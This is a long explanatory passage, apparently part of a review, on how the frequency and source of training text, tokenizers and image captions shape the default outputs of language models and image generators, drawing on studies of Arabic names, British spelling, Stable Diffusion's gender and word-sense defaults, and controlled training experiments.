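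To check whether rare names caused the difference, Naous and Xu counted how often each name appeared in mC4, a multilingual corpus made from Common Crawl. Models did poorly on some names that appeared fewer than ten times, as expected. They did best on names that appeared between about 1,000 and 100,000 times. Their accuracy in Arabic dropped steeply on Arab names that appeared more than a million times. The probability test showed a similar pattern.

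Many of these very frequent names are also everyday words. The name of the dish makloube also means "flipped", and one Arab town's name also means "proposed". Among the most frequent Arab place names, even models with about 70 billion parameters found only around 70% of those with another meaning, and nearly 90% of the rest. Llama 3.3's accuracy was between 40% and 60% for some countries where many place names are ordinary words.

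Western names written in Arabic seldom have a second meaning, because writers spell out their sound, as with "lasagna." Arabic names more often do, and Arabic has no capital letters to distinguish them from ordinary words, as English does for most names. An apparent preference for Western culture can therefore come partly from the writing system, even if the training data treats both cultures equally.

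#### What the exception does to the rule

The rule still holds if one counts meanings rather than strings of letters. Suppose a town's name appears 10,000 times in a corpus and the same string appears 5 million times as an adjective. A program that counts strings would rank the town among the most frequent names, though only 0.2% of the occurrences refer to it. By the mixture formula, a model should read the string as the adjective unless it has strong clues to the contrary. The posts contained such clues, but the models still often missed the town.

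Adding more Arabic text of the same kind would probably do little to fix the default, because it would add ordinary uses of the word along with mentions of the town and leave the proportion about the same. Text that uses the word as a place name more often, such as local news or travel guides, should help more. This prediction follows from the formula, but the researchers didn't test it.

Persian, Urdu, Kurdish and Pashto can have the same effect because they also use versions of the Arabic alphabet. For example, the Arabic name of the Moroccan town of Ouazzane is spelled like the Persian word for "weight". Models generally did worse on an Arab name the more often the same string appeared in those languages, especially for places and food. People's first names were less affected, perhaps because speakers of those languages use many of the same ones. Adding Persian pages to improve a model's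 Persian could therefore make it slightly worse at recognizing the names of Moroccan towns.

### How tokenization affects defaults

Most tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, build their vocabulary from single characters by repeatedly merging the sequences that occur together most often in a sample of text. A common word usually gets its own token, and the tokenizer splits a rare one into pieces. The source mix can thus influence a model's defaults through both the text the model learns from and the text used to build its tokenizer.

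Nayeem and Rafiei compared nine tokenizers on their American and British pairs. British spellings took about 3% to 5% more tokens than American ones in eight of the tokenizers. In the ninth, an Italian one, they took slightly fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. British vocabulary took 13% to 19% more tokens in all nine. Some of the spelling gap would exist anyway, because forms like "colour" and "travelled" have an extra letter.

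Developers also reuse one another's tokenizers. StableLM's tokenizer splits all 3,626 American and British forms exactly as GPT-4's does, and the two share about 100,000 tokens with the same ID numbers. A British company that trained its next model on mostly British text would keep any lean in this tokenizer unless it also replaced the tokenizer.

Words with their own token are also more frequent to begin with, so these comparisons don't show that the number of tokens changes a word's probability. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) describes a way to separate the effect of tokenization from that of frequency. A tokenizer adds pieces to its vocabulary one at a time until it reaches a set size, so the last pieces added and the first ones left out are otherwise much alike. Comparing the probabilities that a model gives to words on either side of this cutoff isolates the effect of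 having a token. The effect appeared consistently across vocabulary sizes, model sizes and types of tokenizer.

Tokenization is only part of the explanation for American spelling, though, since the models also preferred it in the equal-length test.

Models did worst on Arabic place names that the tokenizer kept as a single token, especially when that token was also an ordinary word. They did better on names split into several tokens, where the gap between ambiguous and unambiguous names was also smaller. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, a model trained only on Arabic, whose vocabulary of about 93,000 Arabic tokens is large enough to give many common words a token each.

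Naous and Xu suggest that a word's meanings are harder to separate when the word is a single token. The model starts from the same vector whether the token refers to a town or means "proposed", and it has seen the ordinary meaning far more often. Models with medium-sized Arabic vocabularies did better on one-token names than models with very large vocabularies, but these models also differ in size, training data and design. The names that get their own token are also the most frequent strings, which are the most likely to be ordinary words, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from tokenization itself.

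The British and Arabic findings are compatible because the British ones concern spelling and the Arabic ones concern meaning. Giving a word its own token can make it easier for a model to produce, but if the word has several meanings, it can also make the rarer meaning harder to recognize. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary might therefore reduce a bias in spelling while worsening one in meaning.

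### Frequency and source

Each of these studies found at least some agreement between text and models, but only one examined the text that its model had actually learned from:

| Study | Text behind the counts | Models | Did the models learn from that text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nayeem and Rafiei | Six public corpora, 21 post-training datasets | Open and commercial models | Mostly unknown |
| Başar and colleagues | Published counts from other corpora | Seven open models | No |
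| Li and colleagues | Dolma | OLMo-7B | Yes |
| Naous and Xu | mC4 | Mostly open multilingual and Arabic models | Unknown, but probably similar text |

A stand-in corpus is reasonable for a broad pattern like American spelling, which was in the majority in every corpus checked. It is riskier for a single name or word sense, because filters and added sources can change those counts substantially.

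Even exact counts wouldn't establish what causes the default. American forms dominate both pretraining and post-training data, and most tokenizers encode them more compactly. Each of these could contribute, but nobody can say how much. Nayeem and Rafiei acknowledge that separating them would require retraining with rebalanced data, a different tokenizer or matched post-training. For food and clothing, another factor may lie outside the data. Dishes from countries that people write about a lot may also be the ones that people abroad actually eat.

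The studies provide even less evidence about source proportions. The total number of kimono mentions in Dolma doesn't show how many come from shops, encyclopedias or forums. To find out whether the source matters, researchers would have to keep the number of mentions constant and change where they come from. The closest comparison is between small models trained on speech to children and on Wikipedia, but their training sets were matched for total words, not for how often "may" and "must" occurred.

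Few studies test causation by retraining a model on altered data, mainly because of the cost. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) tracked how often a model had encountered individual terms as training went on and how its internal representations of facts developed, but it made no causal claims because retraining would have been too expensive. The paper also estimated a term's frequency from the model with some accuracy, which might eventually help with models whose training data is secret. The method was worse at estimating how often two terms occur together, which is the count that matters most for an association.

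## Image generators: homonyms, captions and default pictures

Image generators have defaults too, and a picture usually has to specify more details than a sentence does. Researchers can search the training captions of some well-known generators and compare what they describe with the images the generators produce.

### Learning from captioned pictures

Most of the generators researchers have tested are diffusion models, which White and Cotterell (2022) explain in *Schrödinger's Bat*. During training, software gradually adds random noise to a captioned picture until the picture disappears. The model learns to reverse this by predicting the noise at each step, with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, with the user's prompt in place of the caption.

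A separate program, the text encoder, first turns the words into vectors. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open generator, use the encoder from CLIP, an OpenAI model that also learned from captioned pictures. Given *N* pictures and their captions, CLIP's training makes the vectors of each matching pair more similar and those of the other *N*² − *N* combinations less similar. A word's default picture can therefore come from both the captions used to train the generator and those used to train CLIP, which OpenAI has not released.

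### Who writes the captions

Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned pictures. Buschek and Thorp trace the dataset's origins in *Models All The Way Down*. LAION, a German nonprofit, searched Common Crawl for images with alt text, a description in a page's code meant for people who use screen readers. Fewer than 40% of images on the web have alt text, so websites that routinely add it are overrepresented. About 155 million image-caption pairs come from Pinterest, 140 million from Shopify, which hosts online shops, and 72 million from SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations.

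Much of the caption text doesn't describe the picture. Shop owners often write it to rank higher in search results, as in "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper that introduced the dataset of the same name, reports that software couldn't identify the language of 1.27 billion captions, and that the pictures with these captions often show products or places.

LAION kept a pair only if CLIP gave the picture and caption a high enough similarity score. Raising the threshold by 0.01 would have removed about 937 million pairs, or 16% of the dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited which pictures a similar filter favors. It used 12.8 million pairs from CommonPool, a later collection also drawn from Common Crawl, and kept the 30% with the highest scores.

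Before filtering, the most common categories were shops, image-hosting servers, technology sites, personal blogs and education sites. Stock-photo sites were less common, but their pictures had the highest pass rate, 20 percentage points above the next category. English captions made up 35.5% of a sample and passed 48% of the time, which would raise their share to about 57% after filtering.

The filter also widened the gap between the numbers of men and women in the pictures. Among pictures with a single face, Amazon's face-recognition software counted 42% more men than women before filtering and 64% more afterward. By a second method, the gap grew from about 26% to 39%.

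In the same audit, the researchers searched captions for words that describe groups of people. They left "black" and "white" out of the analysis because the captions they read used these words mostly for clothes, as one would expect in text written to sell things. They didn't count how often each sense appeared, and their observation doesn't show what a generator draws.

Newer datasets change both the pictures and the captions. Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) built *MONET*, a set of 103.8 million image-caption pairs, from 2.9 billion candidates. Their figures imply that Common Crawl's share fell from 98% of the candidates to 62% of the finished set, while the share from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, rose from under 1% to 18%. Most of this shift came from dropping small or unattractive web images. The team also blocked several large stock-photo sites. About 13% of the final pictures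 came from image generators.

Aubin and colleagues then had four vision-language models, which can describe pictures in words, write new captions. They used several partly because relying on one would bias the captions toward its style. Two smaller projects, *From Pixels to Prose* (2024) and *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), also replace web captions with machine-written ones. Replacing the captions keeps the shop's photograph but discards the shop's wording. A generator trained on such data may instead learn the captioning model's defaults, such as whether it calls someone "an engineer" or "a woman at a computer".

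A test generator with 4 billion parameters, trained only on MONET, did well on two benchmarks of how closely pictures match their prompts, but neither measures the model's default pictures.

### Two meanings in one picture

In 2022, Rassin and colleagues showed that DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator, sometimes drew both meanings of an ambiguous word. A prompt containing "bat" could produce a picture of both the animal and a baseball bat.

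White and Cotterell's explanation begins with a difference between generating text and images. When a language model translates "bat", its internal vectors may combine both meanings, but it still has to output a word, and in many languages each meaning has its own. A diffusion model doesn't have to select one meaning. The vector for "bat" influences every round of noise removal, so both meanings can appear in the picture.

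They tested this on Stable Diffusion because they could edit its vectors directly. In one experiment, they averaged CLIP's vectors for two unrelated prompts, such as "dog" and "lake". Both subjects appeared in 41.5% of the pictures, only one in 55%, and neither in 3%. They measured only pairs that had already produced both subjects together, so the typical rate for both is probably lower. Averaging "cat" and "dog" produced a hybrid animal.

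The other experiment tested whether CLIP stores an ambiguous word as a mixture of its meanings. White and Cotterell wrote sets of similar phrases, such as "a bat in a box", "a vampire bat in a cave" and "a baseball bat in a locker". They estimated a direction for each meaning from the differences between the vectors for "bat". They then weakened one meaning and strengthened the other, which changed what the model drew. This is good evidence that a mixture can cause the double pictures, but it doesn't show how often they occur.

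#### How often it happens

Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues (2025) measured the rate in *Un-Doubling Diffusion*. Linguists helped them choose 171 English words with at least two unrelated meanings that are easy to draw. They used each word alone as a prompt for 11 open diffusion models, including several versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, and made 50 pictures per word with each model.

Paid raters then marked every meaning they could see in each picture. At least three raters judged each one, and the researchers added more, up to nine, when the answers differed. The raters still couldn't agree on about a tenth of the pictures.

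The share of pictures showing two or more meanings of a word ranged from 2.9% for CogView 4 to 7.0% for Playground 2.5. Larger models did no better or worse than smaller ones. However, 25% of CogView 4's pictures showed none of the listed meanings, which makes its low rate less impressive. The rate also varied greatly by word. It was 59.5% for "heel" and 57.4% for "diamond", but zero for others, such as "band" and "anchor".

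Most pictures therefore show a single meaning, even though nothing in the method forces a choice. The researchers also reported which meanings appeared for a few words that double as names or parts of names:

| Prompt | Meanings shown, as a percentage of pictures from all 11 models |
|---|---|
| "bat" | animal 87.3, Batman 38.5, baseball bat 0 |
| "bill" | person named Bill 69.1, banknote 23.3, payment bill 2.5, bird's bill 0.4 |
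| "stitch" | cartoon character 63.6, sewing stitch 18.0, pain in the side 0 |

The result for "bat" is surprising if shops supply so many captions. One possible explanation is that sellers usually write "baseball bat", so "bat" alone mostly refers to the animal. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024) found in *DiffusionPID* that Stable Diffusion 2.1 relies heavily on the word "baseball" to draw the right kind of bat, which fits this explanation, but nobody has checked the explanation against captions. Kaskov and colleagues had only rough estimates of how common each meaning is and suggest counting senses in English corpora as future work.

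All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the study left out autoregressive image generators, which build a picture from a sequence of tokens much as a language model builds a sentence. Because these generators do make a choice at each step, they might mix meanings less often if White and Cotterell are right, though an image token doesn't correspond to a meaning as neatly as a word does.

#### Ambiguity added by translation

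Many generators translate non-English prompts into English, which can make a clear word ambiguous. Russian has different words for a fingernail (*nogot'*) and a metal nail (*gvozd'*), but both become "nail".

Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 Russian prompts that translate into 17 ambiguous English words. Playground 2.5 drew the wrong meaning in 50% of the pictures. The test's design makes a figure near 50% almost inevitable, because all meanings of a word count equally and the model receives the same English word for each. A model that always drew one meaning per word would be wrong 54% of the time, whichever meaning it chose.

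The results for individual words are more informative because they show the model's default reading. "Nail" always produced a fingernail, so every request for the metal kind failed. "Table" always produced furniture and never a chart. For "cricket", the model drew the wrong thing in 78% of pictures when the Russian word meant the sport and in 20% when it meant the insect. In British newspapers, "cricket" probably means the sport more often than the insect, so the most common meaning of some words may differ between captions and news text. Testing this would also require counts that nobody has made.

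When a language model first expanded the Russian prompt into a fuller description, the share of wrong meanings fell to 22%. The extra words gave the translator and the generator context.

### Engineers, mechanics and presidents

The best comparison of captioned training pictures with generated ones concerns gender and occupation. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5. They used four prompts that didn't mention gender, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt for each occupation. They compared these with 500 random training pictures per occupation, chosen from those whose captions named the occupation. CLIP classified each face as male or female, and the researchers discarded uncertain cases.

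They measured how much further a model's pictures were from an even split than the training pictures:

amplification = |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|

Amplification is |*G* − 50| − |*T* − 50|, where *G* and *T* are the percentages of women in the generated and training pictures. For "engineer", about 25% of the training pictures showed women, compared with 10% of the generated ones, so amplification was 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The average for Stable Diffusion 1.4 was 12.57 points, excluding occupations where the generated and training pictures leaned toward different genders.

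The training captions often stated a person's gender and the prompts didn't, which can make the model seem to exaggerate its training data. On average, 59.5% of the captions stated gender, and they did so more often when it was unexpected. For example, captions mentioned gender for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male ones. Of the training pictures captioned "engineer" with no gender stated, 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

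Seshadri and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts:

| Comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| The 500 captions most similar to each prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
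| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the apparent amplification disappears when the captions resemble the prompts and don't state gender. The last row is less informative about defaults because many of those captions state a gender, and the model drew that gender 98% of the time. With only the captions that don't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

This agrees with the theory that a prompt's wording changes which parts of the training data matter. The model's default for "engineer" is closer to the average for captions that use the word in a similar way than to the average for all captions containing it. Adding pictures captioned "female engineer" would put more women in the data but might do little to change the default for "engineer" alone. Seshadri and colleagues didn't retrain a model, so this prediction still needs to be tested.

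Some amplification remains, and its size depends on the prompt. In the strictest comparison of captions with fixed prompts, it was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of". "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women, so "attorney" has no single default gender. The text encoder may account for part of the remaining amplification, but nobody outside OpenAI can count the captions it was trained on.

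"President" shows the same effect on meaning. Random training captions containing the word were often about presidents of companies, associations or sports teams. Given "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion usually drew a national leader, often an American one. When the researchers selected captions that resembled the prompt, those also mostly described national leaders, as in "Official Portrait of President Ronald Reagan". Asking for a portrait therefore seems to favor the meaning "president" has in captions of official portraits.

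This method could also test whether the pictures generated from the prompt "house" alone reflect the countries or styles in the captions. For now, the evidence on place and style comes mainly from the datasets. The CommonPool audit found that pictures from websites hosted in Western countries passed the filter more often. For style, Buschek and Thorp point to LAION-Aesthetics, a selection of pictures that a program predicted people would find attractive. Developers used it in the later training of Stable Diffusion and the commercial generator Midjourney.

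Some of the ratings behind that program came from a photography contest website. Of its 50 most active reviewers, 41 gave their location, and 95% of those were in the United States, Canada or Europe. Their taste may have influenced what a generator draws when a prompt names no style. Buschek and Thorp didn't test this on generated pictures.

### Who does what to whom

Words also have typical roles. A dog usually chases a ball, and generators have trouble drawing a ball that chases a dog. A common explanation is that the usual arrangement appears so often in the training data that it overrides the prompt.

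Lovering and Pavlick (2023) tested this in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*. They searched about 1.37 billion LAION captions for a combination of subject, verb and object, and found one in roughly 10%. They wrote 769 prompts, used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate one image for each, and asked five people how well the image matched the prompt. The caption counts are noisy, since the researchers judged that 36 of the 100 captions they checked should not have been counted.

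More frequent combinations produced better pictures. For combinations whose reverse never appeared in the captions, a tenfold increase in frequency was associated with a 0.31 rise in the rating, on a scale from 0 to 1. The regression controlled for how often each word appeared in each role.

For unseen combinations such as "ball chases dog", the frequency of the reversed phrase, "dog chases ball", had only a small estimated effect on ratings (−0.06), which was not statistically significant. This goes against the common explanation that the more frequent phrase overrides the other. The way captions used the individual words mattered more. Ratings were lower when the requested subject, such as "ball", usually appeared in captions as the object of a verb.

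The reverse combination mattered in one case, when both orders appeared in the captions and the prompt asked for the more common one. A tenfold increase in the rarer order was then associated with a drop of 0.40. When the prompt asked for the rarer order, where one would expect the strongest competition, the effect was again not significant. Lovering and Pavlick's abstract describes the competition between the two orders without these qualifications.

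The finding makes simple counts of word pairs less useful for predicting defaults. "Dog" and "ball" appear together whichever one is acting, but the model also seems to learn which of them usually acts. To change that, a developer would probably need captions in which balls act on something, though not necessarily on dogs.

### Pictures for unfamiliar prompts

Some generators also return nearly the same picture for unrelated prompts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) call such pictures "default images" in their study of Midjourney, *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. When they entered "pagpag", a Tagalog word for a dish made from discarded food, Midjourney returned a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face.

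The researchers first wrote unusual prompts by hand and identified ten recurring pictures. To look for more, they grouped over 750,000 Midjourney images by visual similarity and kept the groups whose prompts differed most. Prompts from ordinary users repeatedly produced the same kinds of picture. Including one familiar word in a prompt often prevents these default pictures, because the model then draws whatever it associates with that word.

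Despite their name, these pictures differ from default associations. The typical picture of a nurse reflects something the model links to "nurse", but the woman with the cloud appears because the model apparently links nothing definite to "pagpag". Simonen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar prompts lead to parts of the model's internal space that no strong concept occupies, but they couldn't inspect the model to check.

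Default images are therefore not evidence that one source outweighs another. They might help identify words that the training data covers poorly, such as words from languages with little text online. But Midjourney hasn't published its full training data, so outsiders can't look up how often "pagpag" appeared in a caption or which website the woman with the cloud came from.

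## Controlled experiments: the same model trained on different sources

To find out whether the source of the training text affects a model's defaults, such as writing "color", researchers have to train the same model several times and change only the source. Comparing corpus counts with model output can't establish why the model has those defaults.

It is hard to isolate the effect of a single source. Every version of the model needs the same architecture, tokenizer, number of training tokens and filtering rules. Even then, the shares of a corpus always add up to 100%, so removing forums gives every other source a larger share, and either change could explain the result. If a register such as interviews has too little text to fill a training run, researchers must also either repeat the text or train that model on less.

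Chance also affects a model's associations, because its internal numbers start at random values and its training documents arrive in random order. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on stereotypes by testing ten versions of Pythia with 410 million parameters, which differed only in the random seed. Their two tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, contain pairs of sentences, such as one that calls Italians lazy and one that calls them diligent. The score is the percentage of pairs for which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall lean.

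Across the ten versions, scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8% on CrowS-Pairs and from 56.6% to 59.5% on StereoSet. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance, which have far fewer pairs, ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%. An overall gap of two points between two models could therefore easily be due to chance. Training even a small model can take thousands of hours of GPU time, so researchers usually train each version once, and few can check whether a gap is due to chance.

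### One register at a time

Myntti and colleagues say they were the first to choose pretraining data by register. They trained a separate model on each of the nine main registers in the English HPLT text, two narrower registers (news and descriptions of a thing or person), and one hybrid. Every model had the same architecture and 1.71 billion parameters, and trained on up to 100 billion tokens. They averaged each model's accuracy over nine standard benchmarks covering subjects such as school science, general knowledge, physical common sense and social situations.

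| Training text | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Natural mix of registers | 45.7 |
| Descriptions of a thing or person | 45.2 |
| Opinion | 44.7 |
| How-to and instructions | 44.7 |
| Narrative | 44.1 |
| Informational description | 43.7 |
| Interactive discussion | 43.1 |
| Spoken | 42.2 |
| News | 41.8 |
| Informational persuasion | 39.3 |
| Machine translation | 37.4 |
| Lyrical | 35.8 |

No main register did as well as the natural mix. The hybrid, which consists of pages the classifier labeled as both instructions and informational description, did better, at 46.5%. News did surprisingly poorly, given that developers tend to think of edited journalism as good training text. Opinion, which includes reviews, blogs and sermons, scored almost three points higher than news.

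The researchers then combined registers in equal parts. A mix of the hybrid pages, instructions and descriptions reached 46.6%, the same as a model trained on FineWeb. Adding opinion raised this to 47.5%, the best result in the study. Adding narrative next gave 47.2%, and then adding forum discussion gave 46.4%. The researchers also consider spoken text harmful, but adding it last barely changed the score, which was 46.5%. Each addition shrinks the share of the other registers, so forum text may not be harmful itself but may only displace more useful text. With one run per mix, differences of a point or less are hard to interpret.

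Some registers had too little text to supply 100 billion tokens without repetition. The model for spoken text went through its data 3.1 times and the hybrid model 1.4 times. Earlier studies found that up to about four passes do little harm, so this probably didn't affect the ranking much. The model for song lyrics and poems would have needed about five passes, but it did badly even on the first, and none of the benchmarks tests poetry.

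All of these scores measure abilities rather than associations, but they still matter for defaults because developers use such scores to choose data. A developer who followed this table would cut most of the advertisements and shop pages under informational persuasion, along with their uses of "bat", without checking which meaning the model now associates with the word.

Judging by the results for individual benchmarks, the models learned different things from different registers, which makes it more plausible that their associations differ too. The model trained on instructions was among the best at physical common sense and among the worst at general knowledge. The narrative model did well on social situations but barely beat guessing on the harder science questions. The study didn't test associations by having each model continue the same bare prompts, which would have taken little compute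 compared with training them.

### Leaving out one source

In an older study, *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For the experiments on sources, they sorted the 22 sources in the Pile, a public corpus, into nine groups and trained one model for each group, leaving that group out. They fine-tuned every model on the same questions and tested it on 27 other question-answering datasets.

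Removing Common Crawl lowered the average score by 4.8%, more than removing any other group. It was also the largest group, at 27% of the data, so the loss may come partly from having less text. That explanation works less well for books, which made up only 7% of the data, yet removing them lowered the score by 2.7%. Removing academic papers or social media made almost no difference on average. Models did slightly better on academic questions without the academic papers and 5.9% worse without Common Crawl, so a source's name can be a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

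Longpre and colleagues also measured how often the models produced toxic text, meaning insults, threats, profanity or sexual content. This is closer to a default, since it concerns the tone a model takes without being asked. Removing books lowered the models' combined toxicity score by 6.2%, while removing Wikipedia raised it by 4.2%, although Wikipedia supplied only 2% of the data. But the combined score averages results from several sets of prompts. On the prompts about gender, race and religion, 4.6% of continuations were toxic for the full mixture, 4.0% without books and 4.8% without Wikipedia. With margins of 0.6 to 0.8 points, these figures are too close to tell apart.

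A standard quality classifier rated books highly, but they also contained more profanity and sexual content than any other group of texts. Filtering C4 with the same classifier improved most question-answering scores but also made the models' output more toxic. A developer who checked only the question-answering scores would have missed this change in the models' default tone.

The age of the text also matters. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on versions of C4 that ended in 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022. Performance fell as the time gap between the pretraining text and the test material grew, and fine-tuning on text from the right year didn't fully restore it. An experiment that compares an old encyclopedia with a new crawl would therefore not separate the effect of source from the effect of age.

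### Common Crawl or Wikipedia

Ali, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured associations directly in *Understanding the Interplay of Scale, Data, and Bias in Language Models*. They trained BERT, an early Google model that fills in masked words, at four sizes from 11 to 110 million parameters. For each size, they trained one model on CC-100 (a corpus made from Common Crawl), one on English Wikipedia, and one on both in alternation. They trained all twelve models for 8,000 steps.

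Their first measure concerns 28 occupations. For a sentence like "she is a nurse", they compared the probability of each pronoun with its probability when the occupation was hidden:

gap = log(*p*_she / *π*_she) − log(*p*_he / *π*_he)

Here *p* is the pronoun's probability when the occupation is visible, and *π* is its probability when the occupation is hidden. Dividing by *π* corrects for a model that assigns "he" a higher probability regardless of occupation. A gap of zero means the occupation does not affect the choice of pronoun.

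Among the models trained on Wikipedia, the larger ones had slightly larger gaps. Among those trained on CC-100, the larger models seemed to have smaller gaps, and the models trained on both showed no clear trend. "Nurse", "yoga teacher" and "software engineer" stood out regardless of the training text.

The second measure had the models fill in the blank in sentences such as "Muslim people are ___" for about 50 groups defined by religion, age, sexuality, disability and other traits. The researchers used a classifier to rate how negative the 20 most likely words for each blank were. Models trained on CC-100 gave the most negative completions and those trained on Wikipedia the least negative, the reverse of the order on the first measure. Models trained on both fell in between. The CC-100 models typically suggested words such as "stupid", "sick" and "insane", while the Wikipedia models were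 more likely to suggest "wrong", "injured" or "wounded".

Neither source is therefore less biased in every respect. Replacing crawled pages with Wikipedia would probably make a small BERT less insulting but, at the larger sizes, somewhat more likely to link jobs to one gender.

#### What the text contained

Ali and colleagues then looked for causes in the two corpora. For almost every identity group, the sentences that mention it were more negative in CC-100, which matches the models' completions.

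They counted how often each occupation appeared with masculine and feminine pronouns, and tested whether the rates differed between the corpora. A positive value below means the pairing was relatively more common in CC-100 than in Wikipedia, and a negative value means the reverse. They treated values above about 1.64 or below about -1.64 as significant.

| Occupation | With masculine pronouns | With feminine pronouns |
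|---|---|---|
| professor | −4.14 | 1.33 |
| teacher | −3.37 | 2.47 |
| nurse | −0.25 | 2.87 |
| model | −1.00 | −1.64 |

The clearest difference is for "professor", which is associated with men much more strongly in Wikipedia than in CC-100, probably because most of Wikipedia's biographies are about men. "Model" appeared with feminine pronouns more often in Wikipedia, but the value is borderline. With 28 occupations and two sets of pronouns, five or six values would pass this threshold by chance. "Model" is also ambiguous, since in crawled pages it often refers to cars and phones. If the count didn't separate the senses, part of the difference may come from how often each sense appears in each corpus.

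"Nurse" leans the other way, toward women in CC-100. The difference between the corpora varies by occupation, so an average over all 28 can hide opposite changes. The counts also explain the models' gaps only loosely, because the researchers didn't report whether the occupations that differed most in the text also differed most between models.

These models were tiny and their training runs were short. The results are also hard to extrapolate because the gender gap grew with model size for one corpus and shrank for the other. A commercial model has thousands of times as many parameters, and these results don't show whether the trends continue at that scale.

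#### The same comparison in Indonesian

Hanif, Azmi and colleagues (2026), in *IndoBias*, ran a longer version of the experiment. They trained IndoBERT, an Indonesian version of BERT, from random starting values for 500,000 steps, separately on the Indonesian part of CC-100, Indonesian Wikipedia, and articles from the news site Liputan6. They tested each model on sentence pairs about local stereotypes, such as whether Sundanese people are friendly or cold. Five native speakers had checked the pairs.

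The model trained on CC-100, a web crawl, preferred the stereotype in 58.5% of the 544 Indonesian test pairs, compared with 55.5% for the model trained on Wikipedia and 54.6% for the one trained on a news site. The researchers suggest that human editing keeps stereotypes out of Wikipedia and the news. This is plausible, but the test is small, so the gap between the crawl and the news site is about 21 pairs, and each model had a single run.

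The amount of distinct text also differed. Liputan6 has about 216,000 articles, while the training run processed 32 million text sequences, so the news model must have trained on the same articles many times. Some stereotypes may never have appeared in those articles.

Hanif and colleagues also replaced a fifth of the Indonesian Wikipedia text with Javanese and Sundanese Wikipedia. The stereotype score rose in every language they tested, even though the kind of source stayed the same. The mix of languages, like the mix of registers, can evidently affect associations.

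Different sources don't always lead to different associations. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) compares the small BabyLM corpus with a reconstruction of BERT's training data, which came from Wikipedia and books. Men appeared more often than women in both corpora, models trained on each leaned male, and most other trends were similar. Rebalancing two sources can't remove a lean they share, such as a lean toward American spelling.

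### Partisan news and Reddit

In the best-known experiment of this kind, which concerns politics, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued the pretraining of RoBERTa and GPT-2 on six corpora of similar size. They describe it in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. Three corpora came from American news outlets and three from Reddit, and each set had a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning corpus. The "centrist" Reddit corpus came from forums that weren't about politics. The researchers first removed posts that a classifier marked as hateful.

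The researchers measured the models' views with the political compass test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements. RoBERTa filled in the blank in "I ___ with this statement", and they compared the probabilities of words like "agree" and "oppose". The answers produce an economic score and a social score, each from −10 to 10. The social scale runs from liberal (negative) to conservative (positive).

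Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. The largest shift came from left-leaning Reddit, which took RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. Most shifts were much smaller. RoBERTa's average changes depended on the source:

| Further training on | Average change in social score | Average change in economic score |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 1.60 | 0.61 |
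| News | 0.64 | 0.90 |

Feng and colleagues suggest that people on social media argue more about social issues, while newspapers report more on the economy. If so, a source most influences the associations that appear in it most often, as the mixture formula predicts. Training RoBERTa for longer or on more partisan text didn't push it to the extremes of the scale.

The shifts also affected hate-speech detection. The researchers fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa on the same labeled examples of hate speech. The version trained on left-leaning Reddit scored 89.8 at detecting hatred of Black people and 85.1 at detecting hatred of white people. The version trained on right-leaning Reddit scored 88.0 and 86.9. These differences are small, but they remained after fine-tuning on identical data.

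The experiment has two weaknesses as evidence about source mixes. The partisan text came after all the ordinary pretraining, and recent text may influence a model more than the same text spread through a crawl. The questionnaire also turns probabilities into four levels of agreement, so a small change in a model can flip an answer and look like a change of opinion.

### Realistic changes to a mixture

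Nobody builds a commercial model from one source, so these experiments probably exaggerate what a developer could achieve by rebalancing. In the Indonesian experiment, replacing the entire crawl with news lowered the stereotype score by 3.9 points. If the effect were proportional, moving a tenth of the tokens from the crawl to news would lower it by about 0.4 points, well below the variation that Yahia and colleagues found between random seeds. A single word could still shift much more than this average if one of the sources used it unusually often.

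The same researchers also tested more realistic changes, using 25 existing models that differed only in their training data. Each had about a billion parameters and had trained on 100 billion tokens. Five of them mixed Dolma, which combines web pages with books, papers, code and forums, with DCLM-Baseline, a filtered web corpus:

| Share of DCLM-Baseline (%) | StereoSet score (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60.97 |
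| 25 | 61.82 |
| 50 | 61.40 |
| 75 | 63.49 |
| 100 | 61.92 |

The 75% mixture scored higher than both pure corpora, whereas it should have scored between them if stereotypes simply followed the proportions. The two corpora might interact, but chance is the simpler explanation, because all five scores lie within 2.5 points of one another and scores across the ten random seeds spanned about three points. This comparison is rough, since those seeds belonged to smaller models.

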